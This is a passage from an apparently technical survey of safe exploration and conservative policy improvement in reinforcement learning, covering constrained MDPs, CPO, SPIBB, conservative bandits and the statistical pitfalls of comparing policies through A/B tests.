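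Tolerated losses also accumulate. Requiring every update to improve performance can be too demanding, so Papini also considers a weaker requirement in which the user sets an acceptable drop ε for each update. A hundred updates can then lower performance by 100ε even if each stays within its limit. If the baseline scores 100, the threshold is 90 and ε is 0.5, performance is guaranteed to stay at or above the threshold only for the first 20 updates. After 100 updates, it could be down to 50.

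Raising the confidence level does not help, because each of these small losses is allowed. Comparing every new policy with the original baseline instead of its immediate predecessor solves the problem, but the baseline is no longer running, so the records of its performance become outdated as the plant changes.

### Danger as a separate constraint

If the reward is a poor place to encode danger, it may be better to keep the two apart. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of a system with states, actions and rewards. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own expected discounted sum J_C(π) and its own limit d. The learner may use only policies that satisfy

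J_C(π) ≤ d

for every cost. At a chiller plant, the cost might be 1 for every five minutes in which the water is too warm. However much electricity a policy saves, the saving can't make up for exceeding the limit.

People also find it easier to set a limit on unsafe behavior than to choose a penalty for it, as at the chiller plants. An experiment by Achiam and colleagues shows how much the size of the penalty can matter. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot learned to earn reward but violated the safety requirement heavily, while with a weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

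The classic solution adjusts the weight during learning. After each policy has run, the weight ν changes according to

new ν = max(0, ν + α × [J_C(π) − d])

where α sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit. This approach usually ends with a policy that respects the constraint, but intermediate policies may not. In one of the circle experiments, the robot stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its safety cost then shot up because the weight could not rise as fast as its new ability required. In simpler tasks, Achiam and colleagues tried a very high starting weight of 1,000. This kept the learner within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

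Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at every update. It uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. A policy is nearby if its average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most δ (here a distance, not a probability).

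The predictions use the old policy's state distribution, so the true cost may be higher than predicted. In the worst case,

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. A similar formula limits the drop in J. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the policy could exceed its limit by up to 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, J_C can never be above 100, so this bound provides no protection. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005.

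Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates with the full guarantee would be too small to be practical, and describe CPO as an approximation. They add two safeguards. One increases the cost when a learned model predicts that an unsafe state lies ahead. The other uses the next update only to reduce the cost if a policy has already exceeded the limit and no permitted update would bring it back. In tests on simulated robots, CPO quickly brought the cost close to the limit and mostly kept it there, which is much better than a sudden spike but leaves no margin for error.

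In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained learning as the main formal framework for safe exploration. They tested several algorithms on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks for measuring whether learners respect safety limits during training. Papini questions whether CPO counts as a safe algorithm, citing empirical results that suggest its approximations sometimes undermine safety during learning.

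More recent work still aims to reduce violations rather than rule them out. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as limiting the size of the worst violation at each update, which is weaker than preventing violations. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) draw on barrier methods, which add a penalty that grows without limit as a solution approaches the edge of the permitted region. Their algorithm keeps successive policies close to the path a barrier method would take through the region's interior. They report higher performance and tighter enforcement than existing methods that learn from the current policy's data. If the result generalises, it weakens the common assumption that enforcing limits during training leads to a worse final policy. But even with tighter enforcement, an intermediate policy may still break a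 limit.

The constraints in these methods also apply to averages, which can hide rare, large costs. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run has the same J_C as one that incurs 1,000 in one run out of 1,000, if the timing is the same. Constraints that apply at every step avoid this problem, although Papini notes that they lead to conservative algorithms. If the learner can recognise an unsafe state only from experience, it has to visit one first.

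### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A penalty or constraint requires someone to describe the danger. Some methods avoid this by relying on the baseline's record, keeping the baseline's behaviour wherever there is too little data to justify a change. One example is Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues.

SPIBB starts with a fixed set of records from the baseline and counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

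The following single-state example uses values and probabilities from Laroche and colleagues. The counts are invented to fit them, with N = 10.

| Action | Times tried | Estimated value | Baseline | Greedy policy | SPIBB | Looser SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

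The greedy policy always takes D, based on six trials. SPIBB leaves D at 0.2 and moves the probability of B to C, since it has enough data on both. It also leaves A at 0.1, even though A looks like the worst action, because three trials are too few to be sure. The looser version may reduce the probability of an action with too few trials but not increase it, so it drops A. Both versions copy the baseline in states where every action has too few trials, and act greedily in states where every action has enough.

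Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first version performs no worse than the baseline by more than

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2ˢ / δ)] − predicted gain

S and the exponent s are both the number of states, A is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible return. The predicted gain is the improvement over the baseline in a model estimated from the data. The proof assumes that the records came from the baseline.

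SPIBB's main test environment is a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where γ = 0.95 and performance can't exceed 1. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of N = 10, the first term of ζ is about 181, so the guarantee permits any loss. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. Lowering δ to 0.0005, which would keep the total failure probability across 100 updates within 5%, raises the required threshold by only 18%. The main comparisons used thresholds between 5 and 20, so the case for SPIBB at these settings depends on experiments and not on the theorem.

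Those experiments are fairly strong, though all are simulated. On the grid, a move succeeds 75% of the time and otherwise goes in another direction. The baseline scores 0.4, and the best possible policy scores 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a new set of records 100,000 times and measured the average result across all runs and across the worst 1%. A learner that simply optimised its estimated model beat the baseline on average, but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This could happen even with a lot of data, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the records contained only one or two examples of them. If one of those examples happened to turn out well, the learner built its policy around that action.

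Another method reduced the reward for uncertain actions. Its average results were excellent, but some runs were catastrophic when data were scarce. The looser SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The stricter version did slightly worse, although it is the one with the proof. Laroche and colleagues explain that the baseline's choices tend to be better than average, so an action it rarely takes is more likely to be bad, and dropping it usually helps.

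Avoiding uncertainty isn't enough by itself. A *robust* learner optimised performance under the worst model consistent with the data. It learned to avoid uncertain states by staying in the middle of the grid, where it had the most records, but it never went to the goal and did much worse than the baseline.

On randomly generated problems, SPIBB's benefit depended on how good the baseline was. When the baseline was close to random, ordinary learning improved on it safely, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. A baseline trusted with a live system is more likely to resemble the near-optimal case.

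*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual limit. The policy may depart from the baseline everywhere, but by less where the estimates are more uncertain. This avoids treating nine trials and ten trials as completely different.

### The drop at the first update

A policy learned from old records gets its first real test when it replaces the baseline, and until then nothing has corrected its errors. The same is true of a policy trained in a simulator. One such policy, in Darmstadt, did markedly worse on the real heating network.

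Laroche and colleagues measured the drop in performance for a policy learned from recorded data, using a simulated helicopter that has to reach a target area without going too fast. They partly trained a neural network to get a competent baseline policy and collected 10,000 to 30,000 steps of data from it. They then trained a standard DQN on these data, with no access to the simulator. The new policy was significantly worse than the baseline on average, and the average of its worst 10% of runs was as low as the task allowed.

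Adding the SPIBB rule to the same network reversed the result. The average was above the baseline with a threshold of at least 1, and the average of the worst 10% was also above it with a threshold of at least 8. Exact counts are useless when states are continuous, so the method counted similar states instead, giving more weight to closer ones. That works for a helicopter, where nearby positions and speeds usually have similar consequences. In other systems, two states may produce almost identical sensor readings but require different actions.

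### Comparing both policies under the same conditions

SPIBB's original threshold sorts actions into well tested and poorly tested. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, instead estimate how wrong their model of the system may be for each action in each state. This gives a set of possible models that they assume contains the true one. They then look for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the baseline:

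max over policies π of min over models M of [J(π, M) − J(baseline, M)]

The baseline scores 0, so the best score can't be negative. The chosen policy therefore performs at least as well as the baseline in every model in the set, including the true one.

It matters that the formula compares both policies in the same model. The more obvious test, which requires the new policy's worst case to beat the baseline's best case, is too strict. Petrik and colleagues show this with an example in which the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a well-understood state. Both policies then enter a second state and take the same action, whose outcome is uncertain.

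| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a baseline policy returns −10 in one model of the system and 10 in the other, and a new policy does better by at least 1 in both. Comparing the policies within each model shows this guaranteed gain. Comparing the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10, would reject the new policy. The baseline would fail the same test against itself, because −10 is less than 10. In a cooling plant, for example, a heatwave raises energy use under either controller, so uncertainty about the weather shouldn't count only against the new one.

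The best policy under this criterion may have to be random. Suppose one action gains 1 in the first of two models and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of ½.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The difficulty already arises in checking one fixed policy, which requires finding the model in which it does worst relative to the baseline. If only the new policy mattered, an algorithm could choose the worst transitions in each state more or less separately. But a transition that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline even more, so whether it makes the new policy worse relative to the baseline depends on the transitions chosen in other states.

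Petrik and colleagues prove the difficulty by translating a well-known hard problem, Boolean satisfiability, into this one. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes every clause of a logical formula true. In their construction, each choice of transition sets a variable to true or false, and the new policy's disadvantage reaches its maximum of 2 exactly when the choices satisfy the formula. An algorithm that could always find the worst model quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Searching over policies as well doesn't make the problem easier.

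The problem becomes manageable if the baseline's transitions are known exactly. The baseline then performs the same in every model, so the learner only has to maximise the new policy's worst-case performance. Petrik and colleagues approximate this by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They argue that this is reasonable because most of the data come from the baseline. In simulations of a customer website and a battery that trades electricity, the approximation improved on the baseline even with limited data. On the website task, policies that relied on the estimated model could perform much worse than the baseline.

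Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation fails when the baseline has some chance of taking every action, because it then treats the error as zero everywhere and so offers no protection. SPIBB avoids the hard calculation by searching a smaller set of policies. It may miss the best safe policy, but it runs about as fast as ordinary learning.

A deterministic baseline creates the opposite problem for SPIBB. Its records contain only one action in each state, and every other action has a count and a baseline probability of zero. SPIBB must therefore return the baseline unchanged, however much data it has. The engineers' rules at the chiller plants were deterministic, so the exact version of SPIBB could not have improved on them.

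Someone then has to try new actions or supply knowledge from elsewhere. The chiller program explored deliberately, within limits the operators had set in advance. In the battery simulation, Petrik and colleagues could use physics to model how the battery charges and discharges. Only price movements were uncertain, and prices didn't depend on the policy, so data from the baseline policy could help evaluate trades the baseline had never made.

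## Performance lost while learning

Trying new actions on a live system can lower performance even when nothing breaks, because every trial also affects a day's output, a patient's treatment or a user's experience.

### Two ways to count the loss

*Regret* compares the learner with the best possible policy. If J* is what the best policy earns on an average day, and J_t is what the policy in use on day t earns, the regret after T days is

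(J* − J₁) + (J* − J₂) + … + (J* − J_T)

J is the expected reward for a single day, without discounting, so a loss counts the same whenever it happens. The *loss against the baseline* is the same sum with the baseline's expected daily reward, J_b, in place of J*. It is negative if the learner has earned more in total than the baseline would have. Regret is always larger by T × (J* − J_b), which is the regret from keeping the baseline for all T days.

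Operators can estimate the loss relative to the baseline because they have records of the baseline's past performance. Nobody knows J* during learning, so regret is mainly useful for analysing algorithms in theory and in simulation.

### A thousand days

Suppose the best policy earns 100 a day and the baseline earns 90. The table compares five learners over 1,000 days.

| What the learner does | Regret | Gain over the baseline | Worst day |
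|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the baseline | 10,000 | 0 | 90 |
| Alternates between 98 and 70 | 16,000 | −6,000 | 70 |
| Climbs steadily from 90 to 98 over 400 days, then stays there | 3,600 | 6,400 | 90 |
| Climbs so slowly that reaching 98 would take 5,000 days | about 9,200 | about 800 | 90 |
| Earns 40 for 30 days, then 100 | 1,800 | 8,200 | 40 |

The alternating learner does worse than not learning at all, although every second day it runs a policy that beats the baseline. The steady climber finds an equally good policy, keeps it, and has less than a quarter of the alternating learner's regret.

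The oscillating learner loses 16 a day while the oscillation continues, so its regret grows linearly, reaching 160,000 after 10,000 days. Regret also grows linearly for any learner that settles below the best policy, such as the steady climber, which keeps losing 2 a day. Regret grows more slowly than the number of days only if the average daily shortfall shrinks towards zero, which persistent oscillation prevents.

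Low regret and monotonic improvement are different requirements. The slow climber never gets worse, but after 1,000 days it has gained less than a tenth of what was available. The learner that drops to 40 violates monotonic improvement on its first day but has the lowest regret in the table. It earns 1,500 less than the baseline in its first month and doesn't make that up until day 180. A company with enough cash might accept that early loss, but a hospital could not.

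### Conservative bandits

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to experiment with its website but must never let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level. The paper models this as a *multi-armed bandit*, a learning problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. There are no states, so a choice does not affect the value of later options. One option is the default, which serves as the baseline policy.

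If the default earns μ₀ per round on average, the learner's total expected reward must satisfy

total after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

for every t, where α is the fraction the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the total exceeds this floor is the *budget*. Each round on the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each round on an option worth less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

Conservative UCB extends a standard method, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which computes a range of plausible values for each option and picks the option with the highest upper end. This favours options that have done well and options with few trials, whose ranges are still wide. Before playing the proposed option, Conservative UCB recalculates the budget, valuing that option and every alternative already tried at the lower end of their ranges. If the budget would still be at least zero, the learner plays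 the proposed option. Otherwise, it plays the default for that round.

In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, the default earns 0.5 per round, one alternative earns 0.6, and three others earn 0.4. With α set to 0.1, each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried option counts as 0 in the test, so choosing it could use up 0.45 of the budget, and the learner has to play the default nine times before its first experiment. With the tighter of their two formulas for the ranges and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an option that averages 0.6 still counts as 0 until the learner has tried it almost 50 times. During this phase, the learner experiments in about one round in ten, much like a company running an A/B test on 10% of its traffic.

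Exploration then speeds up. As the range for a good option narrows, its lower end rises, and the test uses this higher value for all earlier trials of that option. Once the lower end is above 0.45, further trials of that option add to the budget.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has a regret after n rounds of at most a constant times

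√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

K is the number of alternatives, and L grows at most logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the regret added by the constraint. The two are separate because the learner needs only a limited number of trials to recognise a bad option, and so only a limited number of default rounds to offset those trials.

A simpler approach is to play the default until the budget covers the largest loss ordinary UCB might incur over the whole period. This multiplies the main term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example, whereas Conservative UCB adds a term that hardly grows.

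The added term can still dominate for a long time. Ignoring constant factors, the two terms become equal after KL/(αμ₀)² rounds, or about 30,000 in this example. A busy website may complete that many rounds in minutes, but a plant that makes one choice a day would need about 80 years.

No algorithm can avoid this loss on every problem. Wu and colleagues show that any learner that meets the constraint must have regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀) on some problem, even if the constraint applies only to the final total. The loss is much smaller than this worst case when the default is nearly the best option, because the learner loses little by using the default while it waits.

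The constraint limits only the running total, so it allows some behaviour that an operator might find intolerable. With α = 0.1, the floor in the 1,000-day example is an average of 81 a day. A learner that starts by earning 40 a day violates the constraint immediately. But if it first ran the baseline for 137 days, it would build up a surplus of 1,233 over the floor, enough to cover the shortfall of 1,230 from 30 days at 40. The constraint would then allow the same bad month, just later. The alternating learner averages 84, so if it starts on a good day, it can satisfy the constraint forever. The bound on regret is what rules out endless oscillation.

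### When actions change the state

In a plant, each action affects which options are available later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to Markov decision processes and explains why this is harder. An action that doesn't lower performance now can still lead to states from which the learner can't stay above the floor. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget straight away either, because the baseline has to start from whatever state the experiment left the system in.

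Garcelon and colleagues require that the expected total reward of the policies the learner actually ran always be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have been expected to earn from the same starting state. They compare total rewards because long-run averages leave out what a policy loses before it settles down. They use expected rewards rather than the rewards actually received because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck. Averaging over everything the learner might have done is sensible in principle, but the learner can't estimate that average well from its single history, so the constraint covers only the policies it ran.

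The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of models of the system that are consistent with its data. It finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable model, which leads it to explore. Before running that policy, it calculates how little reward the policy could collect under the least favourable model, and adds similarly pessimistic estimates for the earlier exploratory policies. If the total stays above the required minimum, it runs the new policy for a stretch. Otherwise, it runs the baseline policy. Each stretch can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so the algorithm can calculate the possible loss in advance. Data from the baseline stretches also improve the models.

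CUCRL2's regret after T steps is of order √T, the same as for the unconstrained algorithm it extends. The constraint adds more regret than it does in a bandit, because the number of baseline steps can also grow with √T, whereas in a bandit it stays nearly constant. If the system restarts after a fixed number of steps, as a daily production run might, the number of baseline runs grows only logarithmically.

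The theorem assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually takes the system from any state to any other, which rules out irrecoverable damage. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration can work without this assumption when the system never restarts.

CUCRL2 was tested on a simulated warehouse that can hold six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout at every value of α tested, while the unconstrained learner often broke it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. However, CUCRL2 started more slowly because it had to follow the baseline until it had built up a budget. The result was better than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem's limit on the number of baseline steps for this problem is higher than the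 experiment's 70,000 steps, whatever the value of α.

### Stricter floors

The later paper *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires the rewards a learner actually receives to stay above the floor. Garcelon and colleagues rejected this constraint as impossible in their setting, but it is possible here because the learner can always choose a default with a known, constant reward.

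*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode, so a learner can't use good episodes to offset a disastrous one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same requirement to every round. In the 1,000-day example, a daily floor of 81 would exclude both the month at 40 and the alternating learner's days at 70. The learner can then try only actions that it can already show to be nearly as good as the baseline. This is feasible in a linear bandit, where the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features and each trial also gives information about similar actions.

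A percentage limit also lets the total loss grow forever. If the baseline earns 90 a day, a limit of ten per cent allows a total loss of 9,000 after 1,000 days and 9 million after a million days. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss against the baseline to an amount that grows with the logarithm of time, so the limit only doubles between day 1,000 and day 1,000,000.

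All of these learners can return to the baseline when their budget runs out, but the learner in *SHPRR* (2026) cannot. It has to find the best alternative while keeping its total shortfall against the baseline's average within a fixed budget after every trial. It can regain budget for experiments only by choosing alternatives that turn out to beat the baseline.

### Does caution prevent learning?

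Cautious updates may stop a learner from ever finding a much better policy. Suppose the baseline earns 90, every slightly different policy earns 85, and a very different policy earns 100. A learner that takes only small steps, and accepts only steps that improve performance, will stay at 90 forever. The baseline is a *local optimum*, meaning that no nearby policy is better. Both restrictions are needed to trap the learner. If it could take large steps, it could go straight to the policy that earns 100, provided it had enough evidence that the policy was better.

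Learning through small improving steps can also be extremely slow. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) considers policies made up of T yes-or-no decisions and a learner that changes one decision per update, always choosing the best available change. For some problems, this learner needs on the order of 2ᵀ updates to reach even a local optimum, which is about a billion updates for 30 decisions. The paper presents this worst case as a warning about starting from a poor policy, and a trusted baseline is usually better than that.

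Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019) argue in *Ctrl-Z* that limiting how far each update may move the policy can prevent large improvements as well as collapses. Their method lets the policy change freely, tests it regularly, and restores an earlier version if performance has dropped significantly. On six simulated robot tasks with randomly altered settings, the method improved the performance of the learning algorithm DDPG on five tasks and did not reduce the performance of TD3, a more stable successor.

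These experiments are good evidence that undoing bad updates helps, but weak evidence for the objection to limiting update size. Neither DDPG nor TD3 limits its policy updates in the way Dasagi and colleagues criticise, so the experiments don't compare limited updates with unrestricted ones. None of them shows a cautious learner stuck at a local optimum. The method also can't fully protect a live system, because a bad policy has to run through 20 test episodes before the learner rejects it.

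In a six-state example from *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), policy improvement without exploration got stuck at a local optimum. Another run, which included occasional random actions, found the best policy. The two runs also had different goals and constraints, so exploration may not account for the whole difference. Even if it does, a cautious learner can still explore.

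Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, modified TD3, an algorithm that could reach a near-optimal policy and then suddenly lose it. Their version kept a reference policy and replaced it only when a new one did convincingly better, with ten test episodes for each. Across a set of simulated robot tasks, this version learned more slowly than ordinary TD3 at first but later overtook it, and it had the best average performance of the four versions compared. Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023) report significant gains on robot control and Atari games from a later form of the method, *Never Worse, Mostly Better*.

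These results are evidence against the claim that caution generally leads to worse final policies. However, the new policy keeps changing and collecting data between tests, and caution applies only to its promotion to reference policy. This preserves exploration in a simulator, but a live plant would have to run under the untested policy to collect those data.

Removing caution from policy updates does not guarantee that learning will escape local optima. Papini and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient learning is generally guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

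A constraint relative to the baseline is less restrictive than monotonic improvement because it allows temporary losses. In the example with the dip, setting α to 0.05 gives a floor of 85.5 a day. Each day at 85 uses 0.5 of the budget and each day on the baseline adds 4.5, so one baseline day offsets nine days in the dip. The constraint never excludes the best policy, which by definition earns at least as much as the baseline. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) contrasts this with constrained Markov decision processes, where the limits can change which policy is best.

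The theorems of Wu and Garcelon show that such constraints need not prevent efficient exploration in principle. Papini calls the trade-off between safety requirements and exploration inevitable, and Wu's lower bound supports this claim, but the constraints only delay exploration. The result for Markov decision processes covers systems with a manageable number of states and no irrecoverable mistakes, so it doesn't establish that a neural network controlling a large plant could explore as efficiently.

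A badly designed safety test can block learning. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows this for systems that learn from comparisons. The learner presents a user with two items, such as two answers from a language model, and observes only which one the user prefers. Comparisons reveal how much better one item is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms. CLUCB, an earlier conservative algorithm, tests safety by estimating absolute rewards. The paper proves that using this test unchanged with comparisons can make regret grow linearly, even if the learner knows exactly how good the baseline is.

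Each item's score is its probability of beating the best available one, which depends only on the differences between items. The constraint applies to the better of the two items on display. If the learner fell back on showing the baseline item against itself, the user's choice would be random and the learner would learn nothing, so it shows the baseline next to an item it is uncertain about. This pair meets the constraint because it includes the baseline, and the user's choice still provides information.

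Deb and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, caution again adds a separate regret term that does not grow with the number of rounds. In their simulations, the conservative learners met the constraint in every round, while the unconstrained versions broke it early in nearly every setting. Caution added some regret, mostly where the constraint was tight, but far less than always showing the baseline would have.

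## Telling better policies from worse ones when results are noisy

A rule that accepts only better policies works only if the operator can tell which policy is better. Tessler and colleagues tested the old and new policies for ten episodes each before choosing between them. Ten may be enough for simulated robots, where the difference between a good policy and a bad one is whether the robot walks or falls over. But at the chiller plants, a change in the weather could affect the results more than a change of policy would.

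### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an operator runs two policies n times each and compares their average results. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of σ√(2/n). To keep the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, the operator announces one only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. A true difference Δ passes this test 80% of the time if it lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. So Δ has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

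n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

with z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84. For a standard deviation of 50 and a true difference of 2, n is 9,800 runs for each policy. A busy website can collect 19,600 runs in an hour, but a plant that produces one result a day would need 54 years. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

The table shows what happens with fewer runs when the new policy is truly 2 points worse.

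| Runs per policy | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the worse policy looks better | Chance that the test detects the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.4 | 46% | 3% |
| 100 | 7.1 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 19% | 14% |
| 9,800 | 0.7 | 0.3% | 80% |

After 100 runs of each policy, finding no significant drop is almost no evidence that the new policy is safe. A significant result would be misleading too, because the observed difference must be at least 13.9 points to count as significant, which is seven times the true difference.

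The operator can cancel some of the noise by running both policies under the same conditions. If their paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the required number falls by nine tenths, to 980 pairs. This is easy in a simulator, which can start both policies from identical states. Luo and colleagues approximated it at the chiller plants by alternating controllers daily, so both at least ran in the same season.

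### The apparent winner

Choosing the policy with the highest average result adds *selection bias*, even if each average is an unbiased estimate. If 20 equally good policies are each run 100 times with σ = 50, each average has a standard error of 5. The highest of the 20 averages will be, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, which makes the chosen policy look about 9 points better than it is. The greedy step overestimates the value of its chosen actions for the same reason.

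If one of the 20 policies is truly 2 points better than the rest, it will score highest only about one time in ten, compared with one in twenty if all 20 were equally good.

Running the winner another 100 times on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. Many learners skip this step and keep the first score as the record that later policies must beat. A new policy that is truly 5 points better would beat an inflated record only about one time in five after 100 runs.

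### A steady supply of bad adoptions

Suppose a learner keeps proposing new policies, runs the old and the new one 100 times each, and adopts whichever has the higher average. Half of the proposals are 2 points better than the old policy and half are 2 points worse. The learner accepts 61% of the good proposals and 39% of the bad ones, so 39% of its adoptions lower performance. Performance still rises by an average of 0.4 points per adoption.

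Now suppose the learner is close to the best policy it can represent, and only one proposal in ten is an improvement. With the same test, 85% of adoptions are harmful and the average adoption lowers performance by 1.4 points, even though the data looked favourable each time. Performance declines until improvements become easy to find again, so it can stay well below the best level already reached.

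Websites have the best records of how often such tests mislead. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page. The *false discovery rate* is the share of statistically significant results with no real effect behind them. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) estimated this rate from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. It estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero, and that the false discovery rate was 18 to 25% for results significant at the 5% level and 28 to 37% for those significant at the 10% level.

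A 5% significance level limits false alarms among the changes that do nothing. The share of false alarms among the apparent successes also depends on how many changes do nothing, as a formula in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) shows:

false discovery rate ≈ (1 − p)α / [(1 − p)α + p × power]

Here p is the share of changes with a real effect, α is the significance level, and power is the chance of detecting a real effect. With p = 0.3, α = 0.05 and a power of 0.85, the rate is about 12%. Perfect power would only lower it to 10%. Berman and Van den Bulte attribute their higher rates of 18 to 25% more to the large share of null effects than to low power. With the same p and α, however, this formula gives those rates only if power is also low, at about 35 to 53%.

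On a website, a change that does nothing is a minor mistake. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) counts it as a wasted investment, and finds that up to half of uncorrected discoveries can be false in simulations where 80% of effects are null. In an industrial plant, an update that doesn't affect the measured reward may still take the system into states where it has no record of operating safely. A statistically significant gain also shows improvement only in what the test measured, a limitation that mattered in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update.

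### Stopping when the result looks good

The error rates above assume that the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance. Checking the results ten times along the way and stopping at the first significant difference raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%, because each check gives noise another chance to pass the significance threshold.

Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) report in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40% among the affected experiments. The researchers estimate that if a false success leads a company to stop looking for real ones, it misses out on an average improvement of 1.95%.

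*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* found essentially no sign of this behaviour in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms, and its simulations suggest that its methods would have detected even a modest effect. It is therefore unclear how common early stopping is, and the rate may vary between platforms. The base-rate problem arises even without early stopping, and *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) treats the 18 to 25% as the rate for correctly run tests of a single metric.

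Newer *sequential tests* let the experimenter check the results at any time. One kind uses a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well the data fit a real effect to how well they fit no effect. If there is no effect, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An experimenter who declares success only when the ratio reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter when the test stops.

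*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* adds the base rate of effective changes, estimated from a company's past experiments. If 30% of past changes had an effect, each accepted change has at most a 3.5% probability of having no effect, again at any stopping time. That bound depends on the 30% estimate, which would become outdated if a learner's proposals got worse as it approached its best policy. Kohavi and Chen, with co-authors, propose a sequential procedure that extends only selected experiments. This reduces false positives and increases power, but makes running times slightly longer.

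### Which policy to keep

A learner that restores earlier policies, as in the method of Dasagi and colleagues, must identify the best one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) measured how well the usual rules for choosing it work. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular learning algorithm that already discourages large updates, on seven standard simulated tasks with 30 random seeds each. They estimated the true performance of every policy produced during training by running each one from the same 500 starting states.

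They define degradation at any point in a training run as

(best so far − current) / (best so far − lower of current and average so far)

It is 0 if the current policy is the best yet, and 1 if performance has fallen to the run's average or below. With a best of 100, an average of 60 and a current score of 80, it is 0.5.

| Task | Median degradation |
|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 0.02 |
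| Two-legged walking (BipedalWalker) | 0.10 |
| Swimming (Swimmer) | 0.12 |
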